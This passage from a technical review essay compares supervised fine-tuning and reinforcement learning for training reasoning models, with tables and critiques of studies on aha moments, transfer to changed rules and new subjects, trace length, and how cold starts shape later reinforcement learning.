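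| Training examples | How the team selected them | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.8 |
| 25,000 | No "aha moments"; hard for two small models to predict | 21.6 |
| 126,000 | No "aha moments" | 12.7 |
| 55,000 | All with "aha moments" | 21.3 |

An "aha moment" here is a self-reflective phrase such as "wait" or "I should check". The team concludes that SFT teaches a model to mimic reflection without making it able to reflect. The table only partly supports this, because the training set that did the most damage contained no aha moments, so copying them cannot have caused that damage.

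SFT also hurt later reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 32.5 across benchmarks after GRPO alone and 19.8 after SFT followed by GRPO. This is a drop of 12.7 points, or 39%, for one model, although the paper's introduction describes it as an average drop of 12.7%. The same model without instruction tuning lost 5.0 points. In another experiment, a model trained on 10,000 SFT examples started GRPO with a higher reward than one without SFT (about 0.20 against 0.05) but finished with a lower one (about 0.35 against 0.5).

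Chen, Tu and colleagues contrast pseudo reflection with the "authentic" aha moments of their GRPO models. As evidence, they count four phrases in models that had no SFT on the distilled traces. The phrases can therefore appear without such imitation, but counting them does not show that the reflection corrected anything. They also report that more aha moments did not mean higher scores.

A bigger difficulty is how the team made the traces. DeepSeek-R1 cannot process images, so GPT-4o first described each picture in words. R1 then reasoned from the description, sometimes with extra information such as the instructions used to draw the picture. GPT-3.5 removed phrases that revealed this, including mentions of a "caption", and an automatic verifier kept the examples with correct answers. The student had to produce the same reasoning from the picture alone. If R1 had read that an angle was 40°,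 the student learned to state that value confidently even if it could not read the angle from the image and had to guess. The captions for one geometry dataset were also so unreliable that the team left it out of SFT.

The subject matter is also a confound. Only about a fifth of the 126,000 examples came from the two mathematics datasets, and over a third came from an existing collection of questions about everyday images. More examples made the harm worse in this experiment, whereas more traces usually repaired it in Luo and colleagues' text-only experiments. This suggests that something was wrong with the examples used here.

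### The same models with different traces

Eight months later, Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models from the same families and got the opposite result. Their traces came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which take the images as input and are closely related to the student models. The team used about 50,000 examples for SFT and about 30,000 from the same source for GRPO. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics benchmarks.

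| Starting model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

The two teams' scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B agree to within two points on the three benchmarks they scored comparably. The collapse in the earlier study must therefore come from its examples or training, not from SFT on images in general. The benefit of SFT before GRPO shrinks to one point for the strongest model. Yu, He and colleagues attribute this pattern to weak models producing few correct attempts for GRPO to reinforce.

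The teacher, the subjects and the style of the traces all changed together, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions. A second set of traces, called Eureka-Distill, lowered scores on several general visual benchmarks more than the Qwen traces did. Its teacher had also seen the images, but had itself been fine-tuned on R1's traces. Captions are therefore not the only cause of harm, and a style far from the student's own may be enough. Even with the well-matched traces, SFT lowered the scores of the three larger models by 4 to 7 points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about ordinary scenes.

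Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced Eureka-Distill in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*. They also found that 1,000 R1 traces for text-only problems raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on five visual benchmarks from 50.3 to 52.5. R1 cannot process images, but that evidently doesn't matter when the problems contain none. Traces from a Gemini model for the same 1,000 questions lowered the average from 50.3 to 48.7, although they too made the answers many times longer.

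The same team explains how SFT can look both helpful and harmful by sorting the test questions by how often the starting model solved them in 16 attempts. SFT on Eureka-Distill lowered accuracy on the easiest questions and raised it on the harder ones, and on the hardest it beat reinforcement learning. Sorting by a noisy score produces some of this pattern by itself, because the model tends to do worse on a second try at questions where it was lucky the first time. But reinforcement learning raised accuracy at every difficulty level on the same sorted questions, so luck cannot explain the difference between the two methods.

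| Training for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average score | Uses of "wait" on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 0 |
| SFT | 51.4 | 249,091 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.1 | 0 |

After SFT, answers were more than ten times as long. On a question the model could already answer, the extra text had little benefit and gave the model many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reinforcement learning after SFT left the average at 51.4, which is consistent with Chen, Tu and colleagues' claim that a poor start can be hard to undo. This result doesn't show which starting point is best for reinforcement learning in general.

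### Trace length and self-correction in quantum field theory

Phrase counts are more informative when they are split by whether the attempt succeeded. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on calculations from the theory that underlies particle physics. The model had to write its result as a short program, which a grader ran on several test inputs. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned from R1's traces. One copy was then trained with GRPO on the easiest synthetic problems, and another with SFT on Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct traces for the same problems.

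| | Starting model | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic problems (%) | 39.4 | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Problems from textbooks and courses (%) | 8.8 | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Problems from research papers (%) | 19.1 | 25.0 | 19.5 |
| Tokens, correct attempts | 3,594 | 5,399 | about 5,400 |
| Tokens, incorrect attempts | 9,406 | about 9,200 | 12,477 |
| Self-corrections, correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
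| Self-corrections, incorrect attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

The last four rows cover 100 attempts at each of 80 synthetic problems. The two approximate figures follow from the overall lengths and accuracies. SFT did best on problems like those in training, while GRPO did better on human-written problems. SFT didn't harm the model on the human-written problems, but it barely helped on the ones from research papers.

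Woodward and colleagues interpret the GRPO column as a reallocation, because the total amount of self-correction hardly changed but more of it occurred in successful attempts. This shift may be partly an illusion. The GRPO model solved more problems than before, and the newly solved ones were probably harder and took more work. Adding them to the correct attempts would raise the averages for length and self-correction even if neither changed on any individual problem. Comparing attempts within each problem would remove this effect.

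The same effect makes the SFT result more convincing. The SFT model also solved more problems, which should have raised the rate of self-correction among its correct attempts, but that rate fell. Overall, self-correction dropped from about 3.4 to 1.7 per thousand tokens. The count relies on 13 patterns of wording, such as "let me recalculate", so some of the drop could be due to different vocabulary the model learned from Qwen3.

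In this case imitation reduced reflection, whereas it had increased it in the vision-language and small-model experiments. The starting model already corrected itself about 24 times per trace, and SFT moved it towards its new teacher's habits. Its failed attempts also became about 3,000 tokens longer, so it had picked up the teacher's length while losing some of its own corrections, which is a poor combination if the corrections were useful. It is unclear whether losing them caused the weaker results on human-written problems, because the GRPO run also used more compute, 640 GPU-hours against 5 for SFT, not counting the time to generate the traces.

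The choice of teacher mattered a lot. The student scored 58.4% on the synthetic problems after training on traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest of the three teachers on these tasks. It scored 50.4% with traces from gpt-oss-120b and 47.3% with traces from the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Li, Xi and colleagues had found gpt-oss to be the better teacher in their comparison. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 traces were closest to the way their student already reasoned, an explanation that also fits the results of Yu, He and colleagues.

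### A proof about dead ends

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that SFT can fail to teach recovery even when every example is perfect. The paper represents reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. A single edge leads from the source to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K "diamonds" ending at a leaf, and one of the W leaves is the target. A diamond is a pair of nodes joined by L parallel edges, like a step that can be done in L equivalent ways.

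The model chooses each edge based only on the last edge it crossed and the direction in which it crossed it. It has no information about the target, so it finds the right branch by chance and has to return to the fork whenever it is wrong. Pretraining has taught it which edges exist, and it picks among those at its current node with equal probability. This makes the return slow, because at the fork-side end of a diamond, one edge leads out towards the fork and L edges lead back in. The model therefore leaves the diamond with a probability of only 1/(L + 1).

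The SFT examples are shortest paths from the source to a leaf, so every move in them goes forward. Training pushes the probability of continuing forward to 1. No example includes a return from a dead end, so training never changes the model's probabilities on the way back. In RLVR, the model generates its own paths, including some down wrong branches. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step taken. Extra steps in a wrong branch lower the reward, so the model learns to go straight back to the fork as well as straight ahead.

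Wei and Kim prove that the expected number of steps to the target then grows in proportion to WK after RLVR, and to WL^K, which is exponential in the depth of the branches, after SFT. The figures below give the expected number of steps for a graph with three branches, three diamonds per branch and five edges per diamond. The SFT figures use the paper's recurrence, and those for the pretrained model use the standard formula for random walks.

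| Model | From a dead end back to the fork | From the fork to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 87 | 437 |
| After SFT on shortest paths | 1,580 | 3,181 |
| After RLVR | 7 | 35 |

Fine-tuning on perfect examples made the model about seven times slower than before. When the pretrained model is backing out of a wrong branch, it often turns round by accident, but it may soon turn round again. After SFT, one accidental turn sends it all the way back to the dead end, because it has learned always to keep going forward.

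The result covers only SFT on clean solutions. Wei and Kim also prove that if a pretrained model is fine-tuned on paths generated by the RLVR model, which include the returns from dead ends, its expected number of steps again grows only in proportion to WK. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep failed attempts in the traces, not a reason to avoid cold starts, most of which use traces that contain search.

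The exponential gap also depends on the model's lack of memory. If an outside program stops the model from crossing any edge twice in the same direction, the SFT model needs a number of steps proportional to WKL, only L times as many as the RLVR model. A language model can read its earlier steps and might avoid repeating them without outside help. It also uses the same weights in every situation, so training on forward moves could improve or worsen how it behaves after a mistake. The RLVR paths in the proof turn back only at real dead ends, so the theorem doesn't cover what a student learns from the DeepSeek traces that dropped one idea after another without working it out.

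## Whether supervised training carries over to new rules and new subjects

Wei and Kim's theorem compares two ways of training on a single graph. Developers want a cold start to help on problems unlike its examples, and researchers test this in two ways. In a changed-rule test, they change one rule of the task and state the new rule in the prompt. In a changed-subject test, they train a model on one subject, usually mathematics, and then ask it about another, such as chemistry or programming.

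When the rule changes, the model needs no new knowledge, but it has to follow the rule in the prompt even though every training example followed a different one. A new subject seldom creates that kind of conflict, but it requires facts that the training examples never mentioned. Those facts have to come from pretraining, so the model can learn only a way of working from the examples. A model can do well on new rules and badly on new subjects, or the reverse.

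The starting model's score matters for both new rules and new subjects. If the score is the same after training, the model has gained nothing that transfers, and if it is lower, the model has lost an ability it had.

### New values for the face cards

The slogan that SFT memorises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks whose rules changed after training. In one, a card game, the model has to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A hand of jack, queen, 2 and 2 has the solution 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule and 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2 under the new one. A model that writes the first expression in the test fails even though its arithmetic is correct.

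In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and then has to answer with relative ones such as "slightly right".

Every run started from a checkpoint that had already been through some SFT. The team gave one copy more SFT and trained another with reinforcement learning (PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives), using the same compute for each. All the scores below were measured under the changed rule.

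| Task | Shared checkpoint (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation figures are for single decisions, not whole routes. If a route had ten decisions with independent errors, a model that got 80.8% of decisions right would complete 12% of routes, and one that got 91.8% right would complete 43%, so the gain from reinforcement learning is bigger than it looks. On the card task the gain is small, and 15% is still a poor score.

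The SFT model scored 1.3%, which is worse than choosing randomly among the permitted moves, so it was probably still answering with compass directions. It had lost an ability that the shared checkpoint had.

Two details narrow the claim about reinforcement learning. First, the model could revise its answer after messages from a checker. Reinforcement learning added 6.0 points under the new card values with ten checks, but only 0.5 with one, so some of what carried over may have been skill at revising. Second, reinforcement learning failed without the initial SFT, because the untrained model gave rambling answers that the checker could not reward. Both models in the comparison therefore started with SFT, and then one continued with it while the other switched to reinforcement learning.

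Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules the same. When they trained on black suits and tested on red ones, reinforcement learning raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When they trained on routes in New York and tested in other cities, reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

### Varied prompts and written-out reasoning

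In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained the Sokoban models on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with the moves renamed, for instance as the digits 1 to 4.

Lin's team at first got the same result as Chu's team. Accuracy under renamed moves rose briefly during SFT and then fell to zero. To find out why, they built a "fake environment" in which the prompt asks for digits but the scorer accepts only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of puzzles there and none when the scorer required digits. So it could still solve Sokoban, but it ignored the instruction about how to answer. Lin's team attributes this to frozen prompts. If the list of moves is the same in every training example, reading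 it never lowers the loss, and the model learns to skip it.

This account fits both models' results on Sokoban and Llama's results on the card game. It doesn't fit Qwen's card game results, which were 1% in the fake version and 23% when face cards were worth 5.

To address this, the team replaced the four moves in each Sokoban example with random words and defined those words in the prompt. In the card task, it varied the values of the face cards. It also tried examples with reasoning traces instead of bare answers. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

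| Training | Sokoban, same rules | Moves renamed as digits | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, same rules | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| Traces | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| Traces, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

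Varied prompts almost completely fix the problem with renamed moves. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu's team reported, but on that team's own card test (the last column), they raised the score only from 6% to 7%. This is probably because the test introduces new numbers as well as new rules. The training values never went above 10, and the test adds 11, 12 and 13. A model that has to produce the whole expression at once can't handle unfamiliar numbers, no matter how well it uses the prompt. With reasoning traces, it can try combinations one at a time, and the score rises to 86%.

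The comparison with reinforcement learning deserves less trust. The SFT models copied traces from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that the team had already trained by reinforcement learning on each of these tasks. The models in the reinforcement learning group started with ten updates of SFT and then learned from their own attempts. Llama scored 43% on the original Sokoban rules after this training, against 99% after SFT, so reinforcement learning had not taught it even the training task well. The Sokoban reward also gave full credit only for the expert's move, although other moves may lead to a solution.

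Comparisons among the SFT rows are more reliable, though not perfect. The team sampled 16 responses per question and kept the correct ones, so the trace sets may have been larger than the answer sets. It also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests, which inflates the scores in every row.

None of this explains why SFT lowered the scores on red suits and foreign cities, where the rules and prompts stayed the same. Chu's team suspects that training neglects the few tokens that name the cards because each example contains many more reasoning tokens, so the model gets worse at recognising the cards. Lin's team used no images, so that part of the original finding still stands.

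### From mathematics to other subjects

The usual reference on transfer to new subjects is *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* from July 2025. Huan and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and tested them on other tasks. As Lin and colleagues summarise the results, models trained by reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning subjects and on tasks that involve little reasoning, while SFT models often got worse on the latter. The reinforcement learning models' token probabilities also stayed closer to the base model's. This suggests that SFT damages more of a model's old behaviour because it moves the model further from it.

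Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, think that this kind of experiment stops too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct traces from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch (one pass through the examples), they saw much the same pattern as Huan's team. The AIME score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, the graduate science score barely changed, and the instruction-following score dropped by ten points. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, the programming score fell too.

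They then trained for eight epochs. The table gives averages over three runs. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and IFEval, a test of instruction following, are both from DeepSeek's table.

| Updates | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
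| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After 20 updates the model did worse than before training on every test in the table except AIME, but by the end of training it did better on all of them. Luo's team had found a similar drop and recovery in mathematics by varying the number of traces. In this experiment the set of examples stayed fixed, and the same pattern also appeared in subjects outside the training data.

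The answer lengths in the last column suggest why scores dip. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, so when they averaged 23,300, many must have come close to the limit or been cut off. In one example from update 40, the model goes in circles on a geometry problem until it reaches the limit. Much of the dip is therefore probably due to unfinished answers, and much of the recovery is probably due to the model learning to stop. This can't explain the net gain, because the base model wrote about 1,000 tokens per science question and had no trouble finishing, yet the trained model still beat it by more than 20 points.

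Ren and colleagues held the number of updates at 640 to test whether more updates alone explained the recovery. Eight passes over 2,560 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over all 20,480, with the same batch size and amount of text, gave 46.8%. Repetition seems to matter for long traces, perhaps because they are hard to fit in one pass.

These results show that short training is enough to produce the failure that Huan's team reported. They don't prove that it caused the failure in that team's runs, since nobody has continued those runs. Eight epochs are also not always enough for a full recovery. Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, went from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA-Diamond, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% in the first 20 updates and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end. That score was still rising, so longer training might have closed the gap.

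### What the examples have to contain

The same team kept the model and the training schedule but changed the examples. For one set, they removed the thinking from the mathematics traces and left only the solution at the end. Another set paired the same problems with solutions written by people, which are short and often skip steps. A third used Countdown, the number puzzle from Chandra's experiments, with long traces from Qwen3-32B. A fourth used programming problems with traces from QwQ-32B.

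| Training examples for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Programming traces | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

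(The 44.1% for the untrained model on GPQA-Diamond is from the paper's main comparison. The appendix has 41.8%, which makes every gain in that column slightly larger.)

Training on Countdown traces raised the science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, nearly half of the gain from training on real mathematics, and almost tripled the AIME score. The model can't have learned chemistry or geometry from the puzzle, but the traces do show how to try a combination, see that it fails and go back. Ren and colleagues conclude that the procedure transfers and the content matters less.

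The programming row is even stronger evidence. Training on code gave 89% of the AIME gain that training on mathematics gave, while mathematics traces gave 60% of the LiveCodeBench gain from code. If most of an improvement in competition mathematics arrives without any mathematics examples, the mathematics must already have been in the base model. Training elicits it, and this effect generalises across subjects.

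It is less clear why the human solutions did harm. The paper attributes the harm to low quality, since solutions with missing steps lowered nearly every score, including a 17-point drop in programming. But the tidy solutions that did no harm came from Qwen3-32B, a model related to the student. Chandra's team had found that correct human solutions taught a small model less than machine paraphrases of the same mathematics. Because the experiment changes both style and completeness, either unfamiliar style or missing steps could explain the harm.

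Training on full mathematics traces improved the model's reasoning, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from 20.0% to 53.7%. With the thinking removed from the traces, the share was 23.3%.

### Models that copy the length

The results above are for a 14-billion-parameter model with strong pretraining. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same examples for the same eight epochs produced almost no improvement. Its score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, while the average length of its science answers grew from 3,800 to 28,200 tokens.

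GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model that scores 9.4% is mostly failing to give an answer the scorer can use, probably because it doesn't reach the end of such long responses. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The small models in the previous section did the same useless checking, and this model still does it after eight passes through the data.

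To find out what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues gave both trained models 11 long teacher traces and compared the probability each gave to the next token. The larger model had its biggest advantage on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small model could follow a calculation but was poor at predicting when the teacher would change course. Eleven traces is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the small model having learned that long answers are normal without learning what makes them long.

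Carryover depends on more than model size. InternLM2.5-20B, an older base model, gained 27 points on MATH-500 from training on the mathematics traces but less than one from training on Countdown. Countdown training can only bring out mathematics that a model already has, and InternLM2.5-20B had less of it than Qwen3-14B despite having more parameters.

### Giving SFT as many attempts

Ren's team also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. The SFT model did much better, scoring 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond against 51.2% for the GRPO model. The comparison was uneven, because the SFT model learned from the outputs of Qwen3-32B, a larger model already trained with reinforcement learning, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts. The team is careful not to claim that SFT is better in general.

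Reinforcement learning usually gets far more text than SFT, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to reduce this difference by giving SFT more data. Their GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B made eight attempts at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, for a total of about 138,000 rollouts, while the usual SFT set has one correct solution per problem. They enlarged the SFT set in steps and measured the average score over 12 tests outside mathematics.

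They first cut the set to about 10,000 examples by keeping only the problems that the GRPO run had solved at least once, and the general score went up. GRPO learns nothing from problems where all attempts fail, so it leaves them out automatically. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage in vision-language models to this kind of selection, which favours problems of medium difficulty. That paper proposes filtering SFT data to get the same benefit.

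Next they matched the number of correct rollouts, 39,623, and SFT's general score came close to that of reinforcement learning. Finally they added 98,641 rollouts with wrong answers, so that more than 70% of the examples ended in a wrong answer, and SFT matched reinforcement learning. The wrong rollouts may have helped because their reasoning was usually sound. A language model graded 10,000 of them from each source and judged the reasoning in about nine out of ten to be right or mostly right. Replacing around 10,000 of the wrong rollouts with correct ones made no real difference (43.4 against 43.7), so here too wrong final answers did little damage.

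The source of the rollouts mattered at least as much as their number. The rollouts came from two models, Qwen3-14B and the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had just trained by reinforcement learning.

| Training for Qwen2.5-7B | Average over 12 general tests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 |
| SFT, 138,000 rollouts from the RL-trained copy | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
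| SFT, half from each | 42.9 |
| SFT, 138,000 rollouts from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

SFT scores higher than reinforcement learning in one row, by 0.6 points. The choice of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is about one standard error of the difference. The team also trained each model only once, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and reinforcement learning also tied, at 42.6 and 42.5.

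The model that SFT matched had also written SFT's training text, so reinforcement learning had to come first. When SFT used the same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B alone, it gained 3 points, while reinforcement learning gained 10. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that SFT could have found the same behaviour on its own.

If a model can gain nearly all of the broader benefit of reinforcement learning by predicting the next token of another model's rollouts, then that benefit comes from the text of the rollouts, not from the update rule. DeepSeek had relied on this in R1's second round of SFT.

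### Scores below chance

A problem with the 12-test average affects both conclusions. One of the tests is MMLU-Pro, where random guessing scores around 10%. In the smaller runs, with one rollout per problem, the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. A model that had forgotten the material could still score around 10% on MMLU-Pro by guessing, so the scorer must have found no usable answer in most of the responses.

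Hou and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, while Ren and colleagues, whose prompt asked for the letter in a box, measured it at 34.8%. The score fell to between 0.7% and 3.8% once half or more of the SFT data came from Qwen3-14B. Those models may have put the letter where the scorer didn't look, or written answers so long that they hit a limit before naming a letter, and in either case the score doesn't measure reasoning.

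Leaving out the two tests changes the picture for the smaller runs considerably.

| Training for Qwen2.5-7B, one rollout per problem | All 12 tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% from the copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

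The deficit of SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and the best mixture matches reinforcement learning without more data. So in these runs SFT transferred better than the paper's averages suggest, and reinforcement learning transferred less well. Reinforcement learning's 36-point gain on MMLU-Pro starts from 9.2%. If the starting score were the 34.8% that Ren's team found, the gain would be about 26 points smaller.

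This also puts the effect of scale in doubt. Going from one rollout per problem to the full 138,000 raised the average score for SFT on the RL-trained copy from 38.7 to 43.7. If the larger set only brought the two MMLU-Pro scores up to the level of reinforcement learning, that would account for 3.7 of those 5 points. Separate scores for each test at full scale would show how much of the improvement came from how the model presents its answers.

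Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger training set helps because it contains more rare solution methods, which the resulting models then use more often. They had a language model label the methods in the rollouts and found 138, most of them rare. When they removed rollouts with rare methods from the training data, the count of rare methods in correct MMLU-Pro answers fell from 108 to 40. But the evidence comes from MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, where the count could also change if the scorer missed more answers from one model than from the other.

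A theorem in the same paper formalises this idea for a very small network. Each question has K correct answers, each tied to a different clue, and the SFT data mostly show one of these answers. After training, a test question contains a single clue. SFT answers correctly with high probability if the matching answer made up at least 1/log K of the training examples for that question, and with probability at most one half if it made up 1/K or less. Reinforcement learning succeeds in all these cases. But the proof assumes that reinforcement learning maximises the exact expected reward over every possible answer, so it doesn't need to find rare methods by sampling. The proof also assumes that pretraining has already linked every clue to its answer, so the theorem covers only how the two methods distribute attention over abilities the network already has.

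At roughly equal compute, Hou's team found that models did worse with fewer distinct examples and more passes, while Ren's team found that they did better. The difference may come from the training texts. Rollouts from a student's own RL-trained copy are easy for it to predict, so a second pass adds little and new examples add more. Long traces from another model are harder to predict and may need several passes. If that is right, Hou's runs on Qwen3-14B's solutions may have ended in the dip, since they used one epoch and the small learning rate that had made transfer look worst in Ren's tests.

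### When to expect transfer

The best-supported condition for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to carry over to changed rules is that the training prompts vary whatever the test will vary. Lin's experiment isolates this condition well, at least for text. If the change also brings new numbers or a harder problem, the training examples must include the intermediate steps too. No one has yet shown that SFT matches reinforcement learning when the images change.

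For training to carry over to a new subject, the base model must already know the subject and be strong enough to learn more from long traces than to write at length. If it is, coherent traces from almost any problem with a checkable answer seem to help, even those from a number puzzle. Training must continue until answers become shorter again, so long answers are a warning sign that a run stopped too soon. Training can also go too far. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs, all scores fell, including those in mathematics, and answers started to lengthen again.

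A reported failure to transfer is weak evidence if the run was short, the prompt never varied, or the scores are below chance. Separately, software faults weakened some published SFT baselines. The evidence for successful transfer is also limited. In all three replies to the slogan, the traces that worked came from models that had been through reinforcement learning, and training on the one set of human solutions made results worse. The students were also scored on a single attempt, so we can't tell whether they could have reached the same answers before training with more tries. The evidence suggests that SFT is a good way to teach a student a style of work that reinforcement learning has already found, and to get the student to apply it to subjects it knows.

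## How the cold start shapes the reinforcement learning that follows

Most of the SFT scores so far come from models that were not trained further. In the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning follows SFT, so a cold start should be judged mainly by how well it prepares the model for that stage. A model that scores lower after SFT can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than one that scores higher.

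### When a group of attempts carries a signal

GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts is mixed in this way with probability

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt fails and the chance that every attempt succeeds. With eight attempts per problem, the formula gives these values.

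| Success rate per attempt | Groups that carry a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Raising the success rate from 1% to 20% gives reinforcement learning about eleven times as many mixed groups, which are useful because they contain both correct and incorrect attempts. Making more attempts per problem also helps, but it takes a lot of compute. At a 1% success rate, even 64 attempts produce a mixed group only 47% of the time.

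A cold start can produce this improvement by teaching format alone. Suppose a model finds the right number in 20% of its attempts, but puts it in the place the checker reads in only 5% of those correct attempts. The measured success rate is then 1%. Fine-tuning on a few examples with the answer in a box could raise that to 20%, giving reinforcement learning a signal on most problems. Any mathematics the model learned during reinforcement learning would be a real gain, even though the cold start had taught it none.

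*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* proves a related result for simple linear models learning parity (whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones). Imitation followed by reinforcement learning works efficiently even when long demonstrations are rare, as long as their share of the data is not exponentially small in d. If it were, the model would almost never produce a long response itself.

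A cold start can also do harm by making the model's attempts too similar, which the average score (pass@1) doesn't show. For example, two checkpoints can both have a pass@1 of 20% when one has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt and the other always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per problem, 83% of the first checkpoint's groups contain both correct and incorrect attempts, while none of the second's do. Pass@8 is 83% for the first checkpoint and 20% for the second.

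### Which habits to demonstrate

Two models with similar starting scores can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the Countdown number puzzle. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The training used PPO, with four attempts per puzzle. PPO compares each attempt with a second network's estimate of the reward, so it doesn't strictly need both correct and incorrect attempts at the same puzzle, but it still has no correct answers to reinforce if the model never produces any.

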